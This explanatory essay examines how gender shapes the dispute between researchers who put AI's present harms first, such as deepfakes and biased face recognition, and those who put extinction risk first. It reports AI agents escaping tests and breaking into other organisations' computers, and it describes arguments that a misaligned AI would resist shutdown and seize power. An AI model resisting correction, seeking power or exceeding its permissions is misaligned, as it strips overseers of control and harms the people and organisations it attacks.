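# Gender and the dispute over present harms and existential risk from AI: who is heard and whose concerns count

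## The dispute and the ideas needed to follow it

People who worry about artificial intelligence disagree about which of its dangers should come first. Some prioritize harms that AI systems already cause, many of which fall on women and on people with little social power. Others prioritize the risk that future systems will kill or disempower everyone. Feminist and critical scholars argue that the way people frame this choice affects who is treated as an expert and whose suffering gets attention.

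An example from each side shows the contrast. In January 2026 Daisy Dixon, a philosophy lecturer at Cardiff University, said that users of the social media platform X had used Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, to generate pictures of her in a bikini or lingerie, and one of her heavily pregnant in a bikini and a wedding ring. In AFP's *UK woman felt 'violated, assaulted' by deepfake Grok images* (2026), Dixon called this an assault and said she first wanted to hide and then felt rage. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that Grok had publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, citing separate estimates from The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

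Eight months later Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) quotes the forecast as a reason for alarm. Dixon can describe an injury that has already happened, while Hubinger's figure is one researcher's judgement about an unprecedented event that would kill everyone. Lawmakers, editors and funders have limited time and money for AI, which raises the questions of which harm they should take up first and who decides.

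### Terms

An existential risk is a risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its potential or its control over its future. For example, people could survive but live under machines they can no longer overrule.

Present harms are those AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, wrongful arrest, sexualised deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people), surveillance and the exploitation of workers. The term covers harms of any severity, and some are fatal. Solnit (2026), in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, points to reports of young people who died by suicide after chatbots encouraged them or drew them into delusion.

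The AI safety research community formed around preventing a catastrophic loss of control over advanced AI, though many people now use "AI safety" more broadly. The AI ethics research community formed around fairness, accountability and the social effects of systems already in use.

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and it is a major funder of AI safety. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, and strong longtermism is the view that it is the overriding one. Many people who hold neither view still fear a loss of control over AI, because a catastrophe within a decade or two would kill people alive now.

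### From separate beginnings to a public quarrel

The two communities formed separately. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Both men came to ask what would happen if a machine far more capable than people pursued goals that people could not correct. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* introduced the question to general readers in 2014.

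AI ethics grew out of studies of software that companies and governments were already using. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that a program for predicting which defendants would reoffend was biased against Black people. That year Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a popular system for representing word meanings completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". Feminist criticism of AI is older, and *Data Feminism for AI* (Klein and D'Ignazio, 2024) traces it back at least to Alison Adam's *Artificial Knowing* (1998), which disputed the assumption that AI research captured a universal human way of knowing.

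Klein and D'Ignazio also count *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), a short audit of face-analysis software, among the most widely cited papers in AI ethics. *Gender Shades* tested commercial programs that label faces in photographs as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru had noticed that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 per cent of one existing collection of test photographs and 86.2 per cent of another, so a program tested on either could fail badly on darker faces and still earn a good overall score.

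So Buolamwini and Gebru built a new collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three European ones (Iceland, Finland and Sweden), which all had many women in parliament and together covered both ends of the range of skin types. A dermatologist placed each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types. Buolamwini and Gebru called the three lightest types "lighter" and the three darkest "darker". In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives the percentage of faces in each group whose sex each program got wrong.

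| Program | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Darker women made up about a fifth of the portraits but accounted for between 61 and 72 per cent of the mistakes, depending on the program. Worse photographs from the African parliaments could have caused this difference, and those from Rwanda and Senegal did vary more in pose and lighting. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the South African portraits alone, where the pictures of lighter and darker members are of similar quality. The pattern held, and Microsoft's program made errors there only on darker women.

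The study is narrower than its fame suggests. The programs it tested sorted faces into two sexes, a division Buolamwini and Gebru call reductionist, and did not identify anyone. Buolamwini and Gebru warn that a false face match could lead to a wrongful accusation, but their experiment did not measure that risk. The figures also describe products from 2017, so they do not show how today's systems perform.

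The quarrel between the communities became public in 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories a week later, among them Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who then ran the image-generation company Stability AI. The total eventually reached 31,810.

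The letter's questions ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, and its demands included watermarks for synthetic content and liability for harm caused by AI. Its first reference was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. The paper's authors promptly replied that the letter neglected the people AI was already hurting.

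The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* reported more than 350 signatories on release. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement does not mention bias, deepfakes or surveillance, though the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called it crucial to address the damage AI was already doing.

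Further appeals followed. One in autumn 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, and drew 134,015 signatures. The dispute returned to the news in September 2026. Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' computers. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Commentators then took up positions much like those of 2023.

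Two articles with opposite conclusions appeared on 14 September. Futrelle, in the American magazine *The Nation*, told readers to be afraid and to demand aggressive regulation. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, objected that people who work in AI have mostly made wrong predictions and that their jobs make them less reliable commentators. Coxon's authority came from having worked inside the companies, a credential that Ball discounts. Five days later, Solnit wrote about damage already under way, such as the natural gas that data centres burn and an insurer accused of letting an AI model overrule doctors and deny care to elderly patients. On 1 October Gebru, who had just won a Right Livelihood Award, spoke in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She called the extinction claims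 overblown and described the situation as regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to suit itself.

### Who belongs to which camp

"AI safety" and "AI ethics" describe tendencies, and many people share both or neither. The environmental writer Bill McKibben signed the extinction statement, and in 2026 Solnit quotes him on the damage data centres are doing to the climate now. Marian Rogers Croak signed the statement while running Google's centre for responsible AI, a post usually placed on the ethics side. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute joined the youth organisation Encode Justice in a letter that asked for American laws against both current and future harms.

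An event can also concern both present harms and existential risk. The break-ins of 2026 damaged companies, so they are present harms, and they also bear on whether people can keep control of more capable systems. Ajeya Cotra helped investigate the largest of them, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. She wrote that it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

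Cotra, a woman, fears loss of control, while Ball, a man, thinks such fears are a distraction. The computer scientist Dawn Song, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield all signed the extinction statement. Nobody can therefore infer a person's position from their gender. These examples don't show whether women on average lean one way, which would take surveys to establish.

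### Four ideas from the scholarship

Critics who connect the dispute to gender draw on four ideas, three from feminist philosophy and law and one from media studies.

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw coined the term *intersectionality* in 1989 for the way gender, race, class and other positions combine. One of her examples was a lawsuit by Black women whom General Motors had laid off. The court would not let them combine race and sex in one claim, and the company could point out that it had hired women, who were white, and Black people, who were men. *Gender Shades* shows how separate figures for gender and skin tone can hide a similar problem. Microsoft's program erred on 10.7 per cent of women and 12.9 per cent of darker faces, but on 20.8 per cent of darker women and only 1.7 per cent of lighter women. Klein and D'Ignazio stress that intersectionality is also about power, meaning the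 reasons why some groups hold advantages and others do not.

*Standpoint theory* is the feminist thesis that social position shapes what people can know, and that the disadvantaged can come to see what the powerful miss. Donna Haraway argued in 1988 that all knowledge comes from a particular position, and that claiming to see from nowhere only hides the claimant's own. The philosopher Sandra Harding drew a research method from such ideas. She argued that starting from the lives of marginalised people makes research more objective, because it exposes assumptions that dominant groups share and so never test. For example, a woman who has spent weeks trying to get fabricated pictures of herself taken down knows where a platform's complaints procedure fails, which its designers may never have had reason to find out.

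The words "can come to" matter because standpoint theorists hold that people reach such insight through reflection and common effort, and do not get it automatically from their social position. Haraway also warned against romanticising the view from below. The thesis is easier to apply to harms that somebody has lived through than to events that nobody has lived through, such as human extinction.

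Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) supplied the term *testimonial injustice* for believing a speaker less than she deserves because of prejudice about who she is. In one of Fricker's examples, from *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Marge Sherwood rightly suspects Ripley of murdering her fiancé, but the fiancé's father dismisses her suspicion as female intuition. If reporters quote few women on AI because they call chief executives, most of whom are men, that is an inequality. To show that it is also testimonial injustice, a critic would need evidence that prejudice made people believe women less.

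*Agenda-setting* is the process by which people come to treat some problems, and not others, as needing public attention and action. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw ran the classic test of the idea during the 1968 American presidential campaign. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the main issues, and the answers closely matched the issues the news media covered most. This match alone cannot show that the coverage influenced the voters' answers. Applied to AI, the idea implies that a month of headlines about extinction could lead readers to name extinction as AI's main problem, even if none of them thought it more likely than before.

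Many critics of the extinction warnings also argue that attention to existential risk takes attention, money or political will away from present harms. This is known as the distraction argument, and it depends on the agenda having a roughly fixed number of places, so that one concern can rise only if another falls. If alarm about AI instead makes more room on the agenda for AI as a whole, both concerns could gain.

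## The case for putting extinction risk first

People who would put extinction risk first rely on two arguments. The present-lives argument counts only people alive today, all of whom an AI catastrophe could kill. The longtermist argument also counts the future people who would never live if humanity died out. Many people accept both, but the arguments have different premises, so an objection to one often doesn't apply to the other.

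### How AI might kill everyone

Both arguments need a reason to think that AI could cause extinction at all. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual reasoning before assessing its critics. The reasoning begins with the difficulty of specifying exactly what people want. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then could not eat. A capable AI system with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to stay switched on and gather resources, because both help with almost any goal. If such a system learned to improve itself, it could quickly become more capable than people. Its makers might notice the fault and try to shut it down or change its goal, but if it resisted and planned far better than they did, it would probably win.

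Researchers have seen the first step on a small scale. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes a program trained to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand side of the stage. When researchers moved the coin, the program still played skilfully but kept heading right. It had learned a goal that earned a perfect score in training but was not the one its makers intended. The later steps rest much more on argument. The closest thing to evidence for them is the break-ins by AI agents in summer 2026.

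*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) splits similar reasoning into six claims, each of which assumes the ones before it, so a reader can put a probability on each and multiply them. The first claim, which Carlsmith gave a probability of 65 per cent, is that by 2070 people will be able to build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that plan and that outperform humans in important fields. The fifth is that such systems' pursuit of power will leave nearly all of humanity permanently disempowered. Carlsmith put the overall probability of such a catastrophe by 2070, within the lifetimes of many people alive today, at more than 10 per cent.

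### The argument from present lives

The blogger Scott Alexander put the case bluntly in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022). For anyone under about 50, Alexander wrote, "unaligned AI might kill you and everyone you know", where "unaligned" means having goals its makers did not intend. Alexander was addressing effective altruists, who often opened conversations about AI with the moral worth of people in the year 30,000, and thought this made it needlessly hard to alarm people about a threat to their own lives. Extinction would kill every woman and every poor person now living. Alexander expected that presenting it as a threat to people alive today would forestall the charge that those who worry about extinction lack empathy for people who are suffering now.

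Shulman and Thornley use this point to argue for government spending. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they borrow the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10 per cent for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 per cent for one from engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17 per cent. Spread evenly over the century, that is 1.85 per cent per decade. Five billion people are at least five ninths of humanity, so an average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying this way in the next ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

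They then ask how much it is worth paying to reduce the risk. Their package includes vaccine research, monitoring for new diseases, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research, and they price it at less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume that it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average across all the ways the decade might go. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, and with a steep discount for the delay, the benefit comes to $646 billion. About 80 per cent of that benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, and that share alone is more than the package costs.

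The least certain number is the 0.1 points, which Shulman and Thornley defend as a low bar but do not measure. Most of the package's money goes to pandemics, and at most $10 billion goes to AI safety and governance. On the same assumptions, though, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it cut the decade's risk by about 1 in 65,000. The calculation treats everyone's risk as equal, which is true of extinction but not of a famine or war that some people survive. It also compares spending to prevent catastrophes with the price governments ordinarily put on a life, not with spending to prevent wrongful arrests or deepfakes. It therefore supports doing much more about catastrophes but leaves open whether they should come first.

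Proponents argue that few people work on the problem, so extra effort should achieve a lot. Greaves and MacAskill reported in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021) that only one major foundation, Open Philanthropy, treated advanced AI as a key focus, and that it spent under $30 million a year on it, a figure from 2020. The American government has since set up an AI Safety Institute, and its National Science Foundation has offered $20 million in safety grants, so the problem is less neglected than it was. Neglect also doesn't guarantee that extra work will succeed. A participant in the discussion of *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022) doubted that AI safety offered easy gains, and thought it unclear whether past work, apart from recruiting people to the field, had done more good than harm.

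### The longtermist argument

The longtermist argument has three premises. Future people matter morally, there may be a very large number of them, and people today can affect whether they ever exist. Nick Bostrom showed in 2013 what follows when somebody multiplies these together. Suppose that a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, and that each lives for about a century. That makes 10¹⁶ lives. Now suppose that some project lowers the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸. The project is then worth

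10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

or 100 million, in expectation. The last two words matter, because the project would change nothing in all but one of every 100 million cases. The whole value comes from the rare case in which it saves everything.

The result also depends on counting a life that never begins as a loss comparable to a death. Many people reject that comparison, and moral philosophers have raised other objections to longtermism. Someone who rejects the comparison can still accept everything Shulman and Thornley say about people alive today.

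Longtermists disagree about how far to take the argument. William MacAskill, replying to Alexander, preferred to promote the moderate version, which asks people to do far more for future generations than they do now, because he is more confident in it than in strong longtermism. In *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) likewise describe the long-run future as a key priority but not the only one.

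However, MacAskill and Hilary Greaves have defended the strong version, the view that effects on the far future, starting about 100 years from now, matter more than anything else about today's choices. They claim that in the most important decisions people now face, such as how a society spends its money, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good then than in the near future.

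To test this, they compare AI safety with insecticide-treated bednets, which protect people from malaria and save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century and guess that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent 1 per cent of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. On these figures, each $100 lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in a trillion. The first three rows of the table give their results for three estimates of the number of future beings. The last row applies the same assumptions to the people alive now.

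| Whose lives count | Lives saved per $100 of AI safety work, in expectation |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ future beings (main estimate) | 1 trillion |
| 10¹⁸ future beings (low estimate) | 1 million |
| 10¹⁴ future beings (Earth only, no digital minds) | 100 |
| 8 billion people alive now | 0.008 |

AI safety does 4,000 times as much good as bednets even on the smallest estimate of the future's size, but a third as much if only present people count. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* raises the general worry that a person might agree that extinction risk is serious and still need some concern for future people before putting it first.

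Whether AI safety does more good than bednets depends heavily on the assumed probability of extinction. Greaves and MacAskill chose 0.1 per cent as a deliberately cautious floor. Counting only present lives, AI safety does as much good as bednets at about 0.3 per cent, and some thirty times as much at Ord's 10 per cent. Some proponents put the probability much higher. *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls extinction the "default outcome" unless governments halt the technology.

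With odds like those, the case can be made without counting future generations. The other crucial input is a guess about what $1 billion can achieve, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that they have no hard quantitative evidence for it.

### Where the two arguments lead to different choices

Alexander imagined a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and a 1 per cent chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, and somebody who counts only present people has no reason to prefer either. A longtermist would choose the chance to prevent the war, because of everyone who would otherwise never be born. Alexander thought real choices almost never look like this.

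MacAskill was less sure that the agreement would last. People who care only about the present might expect enormous benefits from advanced AI, judge the danger small by comparison, and want it sooner. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* takes this position, defending faster development by its short-term effects on the ground that nobody can reliably predict any others.

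Shulman and Thornley say the longtermist argument has the opposite problem, that it "overshoots". A government that followed it consistently would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. Voters would not put up with this, so Shulman and Thornley advise longtermists to ask governments only for measures that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. They think such measures would remove almost as much existential risk as a fully longtermist policy.

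### "Long-term" risks expected by 2030

In 2022 Alexander cited the researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052. Many forecasters now expect it much sooner. Early in 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel believed that superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Patel's main reason was how quickly AI had learned to solve well-defined problems in mathematics, a skill Patel thinks matters even more in AI research.

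Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They give a chance of between 35 and 65 per cent that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down.

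Others expect a longer wait. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of AI that surpasses every human expert before 2029 at around 20 per cent, and gave 2040 as a median date for full automation. Erdil doubts that AI systems can speed up AI research much without more computing power and data. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, agrees that AI will soon be superhuman at some engineering work, but does not expect this to change the nature of the models dramatically.

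These forecasts are not fully independent, because Patel and Lifland's group both rely on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before. The estimate surprised Lifland and colleagues, who less than three months earlier had put the chance of so large a speed-up from AI by November below 4 per cent, even in their most aggressive model. Their forecasting method had failed badly, which is a reason to be alarmed about the pace of progress and cautious about the new dates.

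A forecast of superintelligence also differs from a forecast of extinction. In a debate with Erdil, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, said that people will probably not all be dead in a couple of years. He claimed that humans will probably lose control to AI systems with the wrong goals unless AI companies slow down substantially.

"Long-term" is a poor label for the concern even if Erdil's later date is right. Most people alive today can expect to see 2040, which falls well inside what Greaves and MacAskill call the near future. Someone who prioritizes extinction risk may therefore be worried about their own children, or themselves, and have no view about the distant future.

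### Women who defend the priority

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, helped run a 2022 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Shulman and Thornley caution that answers to an earlier survey had shifted implausibly with small changes of wording. In *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, written for general readers, Grace (2023) responds to the objection that a country or company that slows down will only let a less careful rival win. She argues that the AI itself may win this race, whereas in an ordinary arms race one side can win by pulling ahead.

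Grace also rejects the division between extinction and a more familiar harm. In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, Grace (2026) calls mass unemployment caused by AI and the risk of extinction "basically the same issue", because she expects the two to happen together in likely scenarios. Many people regard moderate unemployment as a realistic concern and extinction as science fiction, while some who fear extinction hardly care about unemployment. Grace thinks both groups are wrong to treat the risks separately.

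Women have helped to build both the longtermist and the near-term arguments for putting extinction risk first. Victoria Krakovna works on AI safety at Google DeepMind and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter. In *Near-term motivation for AGI alignment*, Krakovna (2023) observed that people usually consider work on aligning general AI "longtermist", and offered a near-term reason for doing it. Greaves, by contrast, is the first author of the best-known academic defence of strong longtermism. Alexander took the dates in his present-lives argument from Cotra's forecasts. The journalist Kelsey Piper has replied directly to Gebru's criticism of the people who fear extinction.

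### What holders say about present harms

People who put extinction risk first usually accept that present harms are real but think extinction would be worse. When the Center for AI Safety released its extinction statement, it called addressing existing damage crucial. Greaves and MacAskill stress that their claim is comparative, and deny that the good people can do in the near future is small in absolute terms.

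In a January 2026 essay published by Imagining the Digital Future (2026), a researcher who thinks extinction could be more likely than not went further, writing that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". This is hard to accept as it stands, because a woman who gets fabricated pictures of herself taken down this year benefits even if humanity goes extinct in 2035. The essay's case for giving extinction risk overriding priority is stronger if it rests on the number of people at risk and the high probability the researcher assigns to extinction.

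People who put extinction risk first also argue that many safeguards against it reduce present harms too. Shulman and Thornley's best example is that the measures they recommend against a disease that could kill billions would be worth their cost even if they only made another pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 somewhat less likely. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, similarly argue that money for AI could pay for work on current problems as well as future ones.

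For AI, the overlap depends on the cause of the harm. Research into why a model behaves as it does could help its developer find hidden biases and hidden goals. Liability for damage, which the pause letter called for, would give companies a reason to prevent both. But better control over a model does little for the people it harms if the company is content with the model's behaviour. The January essay recommends an international ban on more powerful systems, which would leave today's image generators running. A law against sexualised deepfakes would do almost nothing to stop an AI takeover.

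## The case for putting present harms first

People who would put present harms first argue that AI is already hurting people whom governments could protect, and that warnings of extinction help the companies responsible. The best-known proponents are women, most of them from AI ethics. Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute after Google forced her out. Margaret Mitchell oversaw ethical AI research at Google, and the linguist Emily Bender has written with both of them. Joy Buolamwini wrote *Gender Shades* with Gebru, Meredith Whittaker is president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, and Safiya Noble studies bias in search engines. They stress different parts of the argument, which fit together like this:

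1. AI systems already injure people, and researchers and journalists have documented the injuries.
2. The injuries fall heavily on people with little power, among them women, Black people, disabled people and badly paid workers.
3. Identifiable companies cause them, so governments know whom to hold responsible.
4. Talk of machines that might destroy humanity moves the blame from those companies to the machines.
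5. The same talk advertises the product as immensely powerful, and encourages governments to let its makers write the rules.
6. Governments, journalists and funders should therefore deal with present harms first.

Someone who fears extinction from AI can accept much of this. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind over autonomous weapons, which Buolamwini also wants to ban, and still ranks extinction higher. The critics therefore need a further reason to put present harms first. It could be that extinction is very unlikely, that present harms are easier to prevent, or that justice requires helping the worst-off first. All three reasons appear in their work, and the first is the most open to challenge, given what AI systems have learned to do since 2021.

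### Harms to women and who causes them

Daisy Dixon was one of many women whose pictures Grok's users altered. The New York Times counted about 4.4 million images that Grok posted in nine days around the start of 2026, and conservatively estimated that at least 41 per cent, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which also included men and children, estimated that there were about 3 million sexualised images. Both organisations estimated the number of images, so their figures do not show how many women were depicted or how many of the pictures showed invented people.

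Errors in face recognition have led to wrongful arrests. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for carjacking after a program wrongly matched her face to security footage. She was the sixth person in the United States to report being falsely accused this way, and all six were Black. Six cases that happened to become public are not enough to calculate an error rate, but they fit the pattern in *Gender Shades*.

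Some of the harms are less visible. Noble's book *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) starts from a Google search for "black girls" that returned pornography. In their Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna add defamation, expanding surveillance, and routine discrimination in housing and criminal justice.

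These cases are ample evidence that AI hurts people and that women are often among them. The claim about power holds for Dixon and Woodruff in the sense that neither had any power over the system that hurt her. They could not inspect it, correct it or refuse to take part. But Dixon is a university lecturer, and few people would count her among the least powerful members of society. A collection of cases also can't establish what share of all AI's harms falls on people who are poor or marginalised.

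In both cases it is also clear who made the decisions. Musk's company let Grok's users undress strangers, and police officers relied on a computer's match. Whittaker emphasized this in a Slate interview excerpted in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*: "We know who the actors are, we know where they live". She added that people have some sense of which remedies would help. Facebook, for example, deleted more than a billion records of users' faces around the time it paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit over collecting them. Nobody can point to a comparable success against extinction. Greaves and MacAskill had to guess what a billion dollars of AI safety work would achieve. A funder who dislikes spending money on guesses therefore has a reason to start with present harms, even if she thinks extinction would be far worse.

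### What "Stochastic Parrots" argued

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* whether language models had become too big. The paper is the most influential academic statement of these concerns, though it does not discuss extinction. A language model is a program trained to predict words from the words around them, and the largest in 2021 had over a thousand times as many adjustable numbers as the leading models of 2018 and 2019. Bender and colleagues ran no new experiments, but used earlier findings to argue that the size of these models caused harms that fell on people other than its enthusiasts.

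One harm was environmental. An average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, while an earlier study put the emissions of one elaborate training procedure, which included an automated search for a better design, at 284 tonnes. That figure was far from typical, since training a single small model without such a search took about as much energy as a flight across America. Bender and colleagues cared most about who would be harmed. They asked whether people in the Maldives, which the sea may cover by 2100, should suffer the environmental effects of ever larger English models when nobody was building similar ones for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

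Their next concern was whose words the models learned from. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early model, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. A 2016 survey found that 67 per cent of Reddit's American users were men and 64 per cent were aged 18 to 29. Women and girls made up at most 15 per cent of the people who wrote Wikipedia. Cleaning the data could make the imbalance worse. The developers of one large collection removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex, and so lost pages that gay and transgender people had written about their own lives.

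A model trained on such text picks up its prejudices. Bender and colleagues cited tests in which several models showed more bias against people marginalised in two ways than the separate biases would predict. Crenshaw had made the same point about intersectionality in another setting. Bender and colleagues proposed that developers collect only as much text as they have the resources to document. Gebru still sees the text as the source of the problem. In Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), she called Wikipedia "overwhelmingly Western and male".

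"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes a language model as a "stochastic parrot" that produces text by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" it has seen before, according to how likely they are to occur together and without reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means governed by probability. Readers are used to fluent sentences having an author who meant something, so they supply a meaning that nobody intended.

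Bender and colleagues illustrated the danger with the case of a Palestinian man who posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. The site's translation program rendered it in Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The officers attributed to him a sentence that no person had written. Bender and colleagues argue that such text enters human conversation without anyone being accountable for whether it is true.

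"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) also considers the strongest objection to its own argument. Larger models might improve automatic captions, which help deaf people, so halting their development could hurt some of the people the paper set out to defend. The paper replies that developers might find other ways to improve captions, or mark synthetic text so that people could recognise it. That was a reasonable hope in 2021, but not a certainty. Anyone who argues against large models on behalf of marginalised people has to consider what those people would lose without them.

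### The reply to the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute cited "Stochastic Parrots" in its 2023 letter, in support of a cause that Gebru, Bender and their co-authors rejected. They replied on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks for synthetic media, which they had suggested themselves two years earlier. But they thought the letter's "fearmongering and AI hype" about imaginary digital minds overshadowed these proposals.

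The four authors said the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, and named worker exploitation, data theft, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. That overstates the case, because the letter asked about propaganda and called for companies to be liable for damage. The deeper disagreement was about who acts. The letter's talk of powerful minds made AI sound like a force with its own purposes, while the four authors wrote that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders".

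They wanted laws that would oblige companies to label synthetic media, disclose their training data and the design of their models, and answer for what those models produce. They thought that neither technology executives nor academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money should help to decide the rules. The statement names people whom AI systems already affect, such as immigrants facing "digital border walls", women forced to wear specific clothing, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of chatbots. This turns the idea behind standpoint theory into a practical demand that the people with most experience of a system's failures have a say in how governments regulate it.

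In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". She also complained that the letter's priorities served the institute's supporters. Reuters noted that Musk's foundation was a major donor.

### Threats that reach the most privileged

Whittaker turned the remark about privilege into an argument. In spring 2023 Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn the public about AI, and told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Whittaker told *Fast Company* that Hinton had not shown up when Gebru and Mitchell were taking risks to restrain the companies. Hasnain's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’* also quotes her as astonished that anyone would rank Hinton's fears above harms that Black people, women and disabled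 people feel most acutely today.

She told Slate that low-paid workers, disabled people and people in countries close to climate catastrophe already face threats to their existence, and that AI systems contribute to those threats. A society that takes a threat seriously only once it also endangers "the most privileged person in the entire world" treats everyone else's danger as unimportant until then, even if nobody says so.

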